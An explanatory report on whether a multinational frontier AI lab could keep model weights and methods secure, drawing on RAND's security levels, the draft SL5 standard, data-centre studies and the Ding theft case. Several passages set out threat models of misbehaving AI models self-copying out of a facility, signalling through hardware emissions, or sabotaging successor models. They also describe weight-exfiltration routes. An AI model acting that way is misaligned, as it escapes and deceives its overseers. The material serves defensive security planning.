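# Can International AI Institutions Keep Frontier Research Secret and Secure?

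## What would an international AI institution have to keep safe?

Frontier research is work on AI systems at least as capable as the best that exist. Private companies, mainly in the United States and China, do most of it. Since 2023, researchers and some politicians have proposed moving the most dangerous part of that work into a joint lab, owned and overseen by several governments. Supporters hope that shared ownership would ease the race between companies and between states, leaving time for caution. Most of the proposals stem from worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do, although authors differ on how capable a system must be to qualify.

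A joint international lab would hold in one place what many governments and criminals most want. As of December 2026 no such lab exists, so the evidence on whether one could protect its work is indirect. It comes from design standards, AI companies' practices, and the record of nuclear programmes, biological programmes and international inspectorates. Each of these comparisons applies only in part.

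### Weights, methods and chips

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through a program that gradually adjusts a set of numbers until the output is good. The finished numbers are the model weights, which RAND, an American research organisation, describes as representing "everything a model has learned". The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid for the data, researchers or computers that produced it.

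A thief can steal a model's weights by copying them, which leaves the original untouched, so the owner may never notice. Recovering a stolen copy doesn't end the matter, because nobody can prove that the thief has deleted all the others. The developer also cannot correct a fault in a stolen model or cut off a user who misuses it. Publishing weights is likewise irreversible, which is why Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes it as the widest form of access. *Geopolitical Considerations*, from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, warns that available weights could help rival states improve their military and intelligence capabilities, perhaps substantially, and could undercut American controls on chip exports. The warning is about published models, but it also applies to theft because a thief gets the same file.

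A copied model still needs computers to run on. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, observe that a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival can run 10,000 times fewer copies. This limits what a criminal gang could do with a stolen frontier model much more than what a major state could do. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%.

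Algorithmic secrets are the ideas and methods for building a model, such as how to prepare the data, reward good answers during training, and make the result cheaper to run. They are often short enough for a researcher to memorize and take out of the building. Brundage notes how many people already move between AI companies and countries. He proposes dividing the methods among teams so that any one leaker or defector knows only a part, but he is unsure this would work, since heavy internal division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Stolen methods are less useful than stolen weights in one respect, because the thief still has to train a model.

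Training a frontier model takes a large amount of computation, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The chips that supply it fill large buildings. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computer cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. No one can copy a data centre onto a disk, but it is hard to hide, an attacker can sabotage it, and the state where it stands can occupy it.

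### The MAGIC proposal

The most far-reaching plan for a joint lab also relies most heavily on secrecy. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI development. They argue that most oversight schemes test a system after a company has built it, but a model might become dangerous during training. They conclude that overseers must be present throughout training and able to stop it, and that this is feasible only if all the work happens in one place.

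MAGIC's monopoly would rest on a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute anywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Runs below the limit but above a lower threshold would face national reporting rules and audits. Signatory states would order cloud-computing providers, which already track the size of the jobs they run, to refuse anything over the limit, and would check on one another's enforcement. Later they would also track chips through a registry, and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, used 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times more, to mark a training run larger than any yet carried out, so a ban at the 2023 figure would now forbid the training of models well behind the frontier.

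The ban relies on limiting compute because inspectors can find it, while data and algorithms are hard to see. But the limit becomes less effective as methods improve, since a better method reaches the same capability with less computation. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and would lower the limit over time. The problem matters more for security than they spell out, because if MAGIC's own methods leaked, outsiders could build powerful models without exceeding the limit, and the ban would fail.

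Inside the facility, the rules would resemble those of a nuclear weapons site. Sensitive systems would run on specialised encrypted hardware and be air-gapped, meaning they would have no network connection to the outside world. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Staff would undergo background checks and continuing scrutiny of their private lives, and their work would be compartmentalised so that each person received only the information their task required. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by prison sentences, and could not take similar work after leaving. The site should be politically and geographically neutral. Singapore is given as an example because of its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

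Some of MAGIC's safety research would be dangerous to publish. Its scientists would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe, and would expand those designs only if that succeeded. If this work produced a technique for getting the same ability out of a smaller opaque model, others could use it to make the largest opaque models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want results vetted before release even to researchers from member countries.

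Hausenloy and colleagues are confident that this could work, and write that "With sufficient motivation and resources, secret information can stay secret." Their only evidence is the wartime atomic bomb project, which the US military ran, whereas MAGIC would answer to many governments. They are more guarded about that difference. They say the consortium must be open to all nations, partly for fairness and partly because a ban with large gaps does not work, but they concede that including everyone may directly weaken security. They propose that every member join the ban and share the benefits, while only a small, vetted group does the most advanced research. Most members would then obey, and help pay for, a laboratory whose central work they could not see. Hausenloy and colleagues expect economic benefits and greater safety to be enough to persuade them. They do not address whether states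 would agree to the ban in the first place.

They also mention a looser version, a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, which would allow more varied research with somewhat less security and control.

### Other designs, and how much secrecy they assume

Many of the alternatives are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to Chatham House, governments founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of machines that none could afford alone. Each member state has one vote, and the laboratory is a symbol of science without borders. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a critical essay from mid-2026, cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the label, for purposes as different as testing companies' models, securing European computing capacity and building frontier systems. CERN's ideal of open science is hard to reconcile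 with protecting AI models. Chatham House records the concern that a central institution might have to copy companies' models to test them properly, which would put those models at risk.

The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a version at the closed end, near MAGIC, with all frontier training in one facility. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the deadliest pathogens, as its precedent and looks for ways to prevent leaks. Brundage proposes a coalition of companies and countries that would first protect weights to the highest level in RAND's scheme. Only then would it pool its research on more capable systems, because otherwise someone would probably steal the results. But he thinks the organisation itself should be fairly open about its rules, its staff's access and its mistakes. He argues that secrecy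 about the project as a whole would deprive it of outside criticism and would look to other countries like an attempt to race ahead.

Several plans would limit membership to a group of friendly states. Belfield favours a partnership of governments and companies led by the United States and its allies, which implies sharing secrets among allies and withholding them from rivals. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to build frontier models without either superpower, mainly to avoid depending on them. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a European blueprint costed at €30–35 billion over three years, would start with EU and associated countries and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Outside universities and firms would do some of the research, in-house teams would handle work that needed tighter security, and tiers of membership would protect sensitive technology. CESAER's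 *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a single public research centre, closer to the original CERN and built on independence and collaboration. The "Airbus for AI" set out in the Taipei Times (2025) would not need to keep model weights secret, because its international lab would give away the general-purpose models it trained. Other schemes, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), have no joint frontier lab and rely on limits that states can verify.

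Goldstein and Salib, who propose a lab owned by the United States and China, write that between such rivals "leaks are a feature", contrary to the usual view. They think an AI race between the two countries is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because the side falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can. They argue that disarmament would sacrifice too much, since the same models that have military uses will also cure diseases and create wealth. Models can be shared for free, however, and if both countries had the best one, neither could use it to dominate the other. But either government could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one hidden, so they propose merging a leading company from each country into a joint lab with enough money and chips to stay ahead of everyone else. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version,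 and the two states would divide the computing power for running them roughly equally.

The argument is good for leaks between the two owners, but Goldstein and Salib offer no plan for keeping the model from third parties, many of whom would want a model strong enough to decide the balance of power between superpowers. The joint lab also doesn't fully remove the risk of a hidden project. Researchers would go home knowing the lab's methods, and a government with spare chips could use that knowledge in secret. The lab stays ahead of such a project only while both founders send it their best people and most of their investment.

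*A CERN for AI is a distraction* raises the more practical objection that merging the leading companies is politically unrealistic, so any new lab would probably end up two or three generations behind them. If so, the lab would have little worth stealing, which would make the security problem much smaller but also remove most of the lab's reason to exist.

### What "held safely" means

These designs ask for different kinds of protection, and a lab could succeed at one while failing at another. Three tests keep them apart.

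**Nothing is stolen.** No one obtains the weights or the algorithmic secrets without the institution's permission. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service, or a person or misbehaving AI model that has authorised access and uses it to steal, leak or sabotage. It may also be a member state that takes more than the agreement allows. Agreements would differ on what counts as theft. Some of these labs would treat an idea passing from an American to a Chinese researcher as theft, while the lab Goldstein and Salib propose is meant to enable that exchange.

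The institution would have to **keep anything dangerous from escaping**, which is containment in the sense that biologists use for pathogens. Containment can fail even if nobody steals anything. A model might copy itself to computers outside the facility, or a technician might connect the wrong machine to a network. Publication can also release something dangerous, such as the safety techniques that Hausenloy and colleagues would hold back.

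An international AI institution would have to prevent anyone from seizing control of it or its models. The host state, the country where a facility stands, could send in troops, and RAND's list of threats to model weights includes a military takeover. More quietly, a faction of staff could change what a model aims at, or the institution's leaders could stop answering to the governments that set it up. Any of these could happen without a single file being moved. Brundage regards a takeover of the project as among the worst outcomes, possibly amounting to a takeover of the world, and would spread decisions widely even while keeping the machines together.

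The same measure can protect against one threat and worsen another. An air gap makes both theft and escape harder, but it does not stop soldiers from seizing the site. Giving several members a copy of the weights prevents any one of them from monopolising the weights by force, but it gives thieves more targets. Strict compartmentalisation makes spying harder, but it can also prevent honest staff from noticing that a colleague has changed the model.

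### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have reached the stage of talks. They agreed on a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held a first dialogue in September, while President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Later that month the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that no one had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese statement refers to it simply as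 an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which quotes both governments' statements. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned against regulation that might hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control. They agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither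 agreement amounts to shared research, and BigGo Finance reported that Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Goldstein and Salib's lab would require nearly the opposite, an equal division of computing power.

Allies have cooperated more on supplies than on science. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to models. At the 2026 G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition under American leadership to guard against AI's risks. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead one. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an exchange at Davos in January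 2026 in which DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, said he would favour a pause in building bigger models if every other major company accepted one. He also said he had always dreamed that the field would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near.

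## What would it take to protect such a facility from a major state?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual terms for discussing this question. It is based on interviews with about 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and American national security agencies. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should be able to stop.

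| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
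| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state backing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, state backing |

RAND estimated that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of their highest priorities. Whether a joint lab needs SL5 therefore depends on how badly rival states want what it has. A lab with a worldwide monopoly on frontier research, like MAGIC, would be among the top targets of any intelligence service. Spending $1 billion to steal its research would cost far less than a leading training run, which Abecassis and colleagues expected to cost several times that by 2028. A lab that gave its models away, or trailed well behind the companies, could manage with less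 security. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, similarly thinks an American government project would need SL5 only if it were critical to keep out a major state's top-priority operations.

No one has tested an SL5 system against an operation of this size, so the levels are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one. Its SL5 measures include a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, and eight independent layers of security,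 compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. SL5 has more layers because a major state probably knows of flaws that the defenders don't, and may get through several layers before anyone notices.

In one respect, RAND's analysis suits a company better than a joint lab, because RAND mostly considers a foreign state working in secret. RAND also warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders. At a joint lab, one of the owners may be the host state, and the others are foreign powers with staff inside the building.

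### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned RAND's top security level into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI companies, data centre operators, chip makers and government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants American AI companies to be able to switch on SL5 protection within three to six months of deciding to.

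The draft covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce, so that companies have the option by 2028 or 2029. Nobody could build a secure lab from it alone. Thiergart and colleagues expect its users to add most of the controls from existing American government standards for highly sensitive systems.

They assume an attacker of RAND's top class: the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and with access that a state has built up over decades. They mainly consider an AI company approaching the point where its models can do all of its research. By then, they argue, more of a model's value comes from speeding up research than from serving customers, which makes it easier for the company to cut the model off from the internet. This would be easier still for a government-funded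 lab, because it would not need customers.

The draft covers the weights of designated models, the research and software that would help someone build an equally capable model, and the data going into and out of the models. It is meant to prevent tampering and sabotage as well as theft. Many of the defences against spies should also work against a misbehaving AI model, but Thiergart and colleagues leave measures aimed specifically at that threat to a later version.

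### The network

The outermost defence is an air gap around the whole SL5 network. It rules out ordinary remote break-ins, which are the attacks a foreign state can carry out with the least risk to its own people.

That network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and the chips that run them. Training, running and adjusting models, and studying their internal workings, all happen there because they require the weights. Only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Human and AI researchers do their exploratory work in the wider network, where untested code runs in confined environments away from the weights. This separation guards against insiders and intruders who have crossed the air gap. Most experiments also avoid the slow checks that the enclaves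 require.

The last barrier is a physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. Because hardware enforces the cap, it should hold even when other defences have failed and nobody has noticed the theft. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a cap that suits the size of its models, so the numbers that follow are illustrative.

A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits. If the link out of the enclave carries 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second, copying the model out takes about 93 days. At 100 kilobits per second it takes about 2.5 years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model more than once. These figures assume that the thief can use the whole link and that nobody notices during the transfer. A five-terabyte model would take five times as long, while a thief who settled for a compressed copy would need less time.

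The cap also slows legitimate work. At 100 kilobits per second, an enclave can send out 12,500 characters of uncompressed text a second. About 40 AI agents, each writing 50 words a second, would use all of that, and a lab that had automated its research might want to run thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving the systems that need the most data into the enclave, removing a model's working notes from its answers, and sending out only summaries, or plans that weaker models outside could carry out.

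RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and said they would disrupt little work, while others thought them ineffective and crippling to legitimate use. How well a cap works depends largely on how large the model is compared with the output that has to leave the facility. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that an organisation whose models are not much larger than its necessary output will need some other defence.

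Weights sometimes have to move between sites, for instance when a company trains one model in several data centres. But each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may join two enclaves directly, so staff would have to use encrypted disks to carry anything too large for the cap. Other traffic between sites may use a long-distance line if it passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

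Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can be made safe against a major state, even with several such devices. If none can, training one model across distant sites may be impossible or require very different methods. They mention exchanging training updates once a day by disk, but call the idea speculative. Members of a joint lab might want to spread a training run over several countries so that none holds all the machines, but under these rules they probably could not.

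### Buildings, chips and suppliers

All machines on the SL5 network, and all desks where people use it, must be inside "red zones". These follow the American rules for the sealed rooms where intelligence agencies handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding and separate treatment of the power supply keep the equipment from leaking information about what it is doing. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside. People enter through double-doored vestibules that prevent one person from following another in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material.

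The cabinets that hold the weights need their own shielding, strong enough to weaken a signal by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of its power. The building rules mainly protect against intruders, eavesdroppers and hidden devices. The cabinets also guard against a newer risk, because Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced AI model might learn to signal to the outside world through its hardware's emissions.

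Frontier models run on thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, which work alongside ordinary computers. Thiergart and colleagues plan for the possibility that an attacker already controls the ordinary computers. Data should be encrypted whenever it enters or leaves an accelerator and readable only inside it, and the accelerator should be able to block the computer beside it from accessing its memory. Accelerators should also encrypt what they send one another, prove their identity before exchanging data, refuse unsigned code and resist physical tampering. These features protect the model's weights from intruders who have taken over the surrounding machines and from technicians with a legitimate reason to handle those machines.

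The general approach is called confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit but not during use, because a chip must decrypt the numbers before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing is designed to protect them during use as well. RAND's interviewees, who disagreed about much else, overwhelmingly saw it as the next step for protecting weights. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have since published a fuller account of how to run models this way. Current accelerators fall short of the SL5 requirements. Designers must build the missing features into a chip years before delivery, so a lab has to persuade manufacturers early.

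All these protections fail if someone has altered the equipment before it arrives. The supply chain rules are meant to catch hidden changes and counterfeit parts. They require a lab to keep an inventory of its suppliers, screen the people who develop critical components, inspect and test equipment, and hold subcontractors to the same terms as the main contractor. The rules also favour buying from several manufacturers, but few companies make frontier AI chips, so a lab may have no second supplier.

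Thiergart and colleagues are equally suspicious of the data that a lab must keep bringing in despite the air gap. A hostile state could plant text, code or images that make a model misbehave or corrupt its research. Under the draft, all incoming data stays in a separate staging area while automatic filters examine it and people review what the filters flag. Thiergart and colleagues describe even the best available filters as insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They require organisations to invest in better detection, but list whether the necessary breakthroughs will come as an open question. The danger grows as models take over more of the research, because a corrupted model could then sabotage the design of its successors.

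### The staff

The draft divides jobs into five tiers by how close they bring a person to the protected models and the systems that guard them. Everyone completes a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. Staff in the lowest two tiers sign an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. Those in the third tier also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those in the fourth give notice of travel. Custodians of the weights, who make up the fifth tier, work under intensive monitoring, undergo a new check every 13 months, and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Investigators also interview candidates for the top two tiers, along with their referees.

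Even a custodian is not allowed to act alone. Two authorised people must be present in a red zone at all times, and critical operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one of them from a custodian. A lab can enforce the two-approval rule by splitting the decryption key among several holders, so that a set number of them must agree before it works. A foreign intelligence service that has bribed or blackmailed one employee still has to get past a second.

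Experts disagree about how many people the strictest rules would have to cover. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would affect only the small groups working directly on frontier models, because most of a lab's work does not require reading the weights. The 2026 draft seems to affect many more people. It requires people to use the isolated network from a red zone, which only those with the highest clearance may enter without an escort. Unless a later version relaxes this, most researchers would need either that clearance or a constant escort.

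The draft also does not settle whether a private employer can vet people well enough. A company can check only the records the law lets it see, and privacy law in places such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors staff afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from government or new legal powers. The governments behind a joint lab could vet staff themselves, though each would be vouching for its own citizens to the others.

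### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

The bandwidth cap works because weights are large, but an algorithmic secret may be only a page long. Ten pages of plain text, or about 30,000 characters, would cross the illustrative 100-kilobit link in less than three seconds, and 50,000 lines of code would take less than three minutes. Any cap low enough to prevent this would also stop the lab from working. A researcher could also remember the method and take it out without using the link.

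*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, extended the five levels to this problem with the help of 20 experts. It found little connection between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to guard. A complete system for training a model may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. But the attention mechanism central to modern language models is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Other ideas, such as having models reason at length before they answer, are visible from outside once a product is on sale.

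Such ideas are very valuable to a rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years of progress could get the same result with about an eighth of the computing power. Stolen methods also stay useful for longer than stolen weights, because a model soon goes out of date but a method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

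The experts rated several ways of obtaining an idea as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because they rely on mistakes by the defender. They worried most about people, including honest employees who say too much at a conference or a party. The physical and hardware protections in the SL5 draft offer little protection against such leaks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their defence around compartmentalisation. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments, each with its own list of authorised people, and the fourth separates them with encryption. By the fourth level, staff must also report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and have their publications and online posts reviewed. They take compulsory holidays too, because irregularities often surface when someone is away. At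 the fifth level, nobody works remotely on the protected ideas, some staff may live on site, and nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Supplies also reach different compartments through separate channels.

This would restrict far more of a lab's daily work than guarding weights does. It would also interfere with research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that keeping people to a single compartment is particularly hard in AI research. Their experts generally accepted that strong measures would be effective and costly, but disagreed about whether the benefit would justify the cost in a given organisation. Those from intelligence thought shielded and soundproofed rooms were essential against states, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

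AI models make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant with access to all of a lab's software may reveal one team's secrets to another. If models come to do most of the research, the lab will have to either restrict their access as strictly as it restricts people's, which would make them less useful, or give some of them access to everything.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some ideas give their owner an advantage for only weeks before others discover them independently, while other ideas may stay valuable for years. Temporary secrecy can still be useful to a company that wants a commercial lead. It would be less useful to MAGIC, because independent discovery of a method would weaken MAGIC's compute limit as much as a leak would.

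### Running a finished model

A facility that does less is easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities for inference, which means running trained models rather than training new ones. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would give each component only the functions it needs, and would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components meet their specifications.

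RAND says developers could build such centres today with proven technology, though only two years earlier it judged SL5 out of reach. The narrower task probably explains much of the change. A finished model can enter the building once and never leave. Its software can stay fixed, which makes formal methods practical, because changing a program can invalidate proofs about it. The only regular traffic is questions going in and answers coming out, and designers can strictly limit the format of both.

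A research lab has none of these advantages. Its code changes daily, and each change might introduce a flaw or hide malicious code. Researchers need to retrain models and examine their inner workings, which requires much closer access to the weights than asking a model questions does. New data keeps arriving from outside, and many more people have to understand how the system works.

Even for inference, RAND recommends its design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because it limits connections, fixes the software and restricts physical access. A public service would be much harder to protect. As Nevo told AI Frontiers, there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Cryptographers have decades of experience showing that a key can be used 100 million times without being revealed, and AI developers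 have no comparable experience. A customer can also collect a model's answers and train a cheaper imitation on them without breaking in. A joint lab that promised every member the benefits of its models would therefore have to weigh the benefit of adding each user against the risk that its models would be stolen or copied.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the American government start with the easier kind of facility, small pilot centres that would run models but not train them. Engineers could test the technology there, and staff could learn to operate it. The centres could also house a model found after training to need protection. Full-scale SL5 sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

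## How close is anyone to that protection in 2026?

Anthropic says that no frontier AI developer, itself included, can reliably protect its models from sophisticated insiders or from states that attack through a series of software flaws nobody else knows about. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, the protections around Anthropic's model weights are meant to stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not those stronger attackers. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, though SL3 should also stop some insiders.

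In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures. The companies do not publish their levels, so this was a personal estimate from someone who works with them. Thiergart also said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops.

Several of Anthropic's controls resemble those in the SL5 draft. It limits how fast data can leave, requires two people to approve access to weights, and lets only listed software run. But the public report redacts caveats on six of its ten listed controls, so outsiders cannot tell how complete those controls are. Some basic measures are also recent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a drive that began in April, when the company judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product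 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

Other developers have made security promises that are hard to compare with their actual protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers 12 companies' policies and lists the security of weights among their shared components. METR's example policy, *Safety Security Framework*, is based on the European Union's code of practice and calls for at least SL3, with more security for riskier models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says that some safeguards for more capable models would probably be "difficult or impossible" for a company to achieve alone. Its example is preventing states from misusing models, which is a different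 problem from preventing theft.

Governments could help vet staff, but Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the AI industry and points out that many of the industry's technical staff are not American citizens. A joint lab would need a quicker way to vet an even more international workforce.

### Data centres without a standard

A joint lab that took over existing data centres would inherit their weaknesses. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy with input from 21 specialists, concludes that the centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It adds that foreign states frequently breach even high-security government systems.

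The study singles out three neglected kinds of attack. An intruder can work out an encryption key by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against this, and their secret designs make it hard for independent researchers to check. An attacker can also alter a cable or a cooling or power component before installation. And a thief who is already inside can send the weights out over the main network, over the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, or through a hidden channel.

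IAPS expects companies to spend too little on these problems because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. Adding protection after construction also costs more than building it in. Shortages of energy and building permits will push many data centres outside the West, where IAPS thinks they will be especially vulnerable. These findings favour a purpose-built site for a joint lab. The study also recommends no longer buying key components from China, but a lab with China as a member could hardly adopt that remedy unchanged.

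Operators who want better security have no established standard to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a single-owner data centre that trains frontier models. It found much of value in them, but they were not written with AI training in mind. Ordinary networks concentrate their defences at the boundary and inspect what crosses it. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between chips, in volumes that may be too large to inspect. Administrators also manage thousands of machines through small built-in controllers, and an intruder who takes over this management system can spread through the whole cluster.

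Another gap concerns checkpoints, the portable copies of a partly trained model that developers save so that a failed run can resume. The foundation found that existing standards do not protect them well enough. Large clusters need many checkpoints because, as *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports, their hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. A lab that trains models therefore has to guard a growing number of copies, far more than a centre that only runs finished models.

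Guo and Tomlinson's work is an early step towards a US government standard. NIST, the American standards agency, published it as a draft in July 2026 and took comments until late September. It analyses threats to the computing environment, and leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to a separate effort. Like the SL5 draft, it mentions that high-security centres can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that both drafts also raise concerns about training one model across several sites. The NIST guidance is voluntary for companies, although American agencies have often written earlier NIST publications into their contracts.

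RAND has been working on a standard for SL3. NIST (2026) included it in the programme of a July workshop, along with the SL5 draft and a data centre security framework from the agency's AI centre. An SL3 standard would give companies an easier target than SL5 and governments something to check, but meeting it would not protect a joint lab from leading intelligence agencies.

### Known thefts

One of the best-documented thefts from an AI company took little skill. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that over the course of a year, starting in May 2022, Ding copied more than 500 of the company's confidential files to a private cloud storage account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them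 into a supercomputer. During this period, a Chinese technology company was courting Ding, who founded another in 2023. Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer that December, shortly before leaving Google.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant the thefts to benefit the Chinese government or knew they would. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day short of a year. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret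 theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has imposed sanctions on Ding's business network.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but the uploads continued for a year at a company that Thiergart says most people regard as a leader in security. The outcome is also discouraging for MAGIC, which would rely partly on the threat of prison to keep its staff quiet. Each of the seven remaining counts carried up to ten years in prison.

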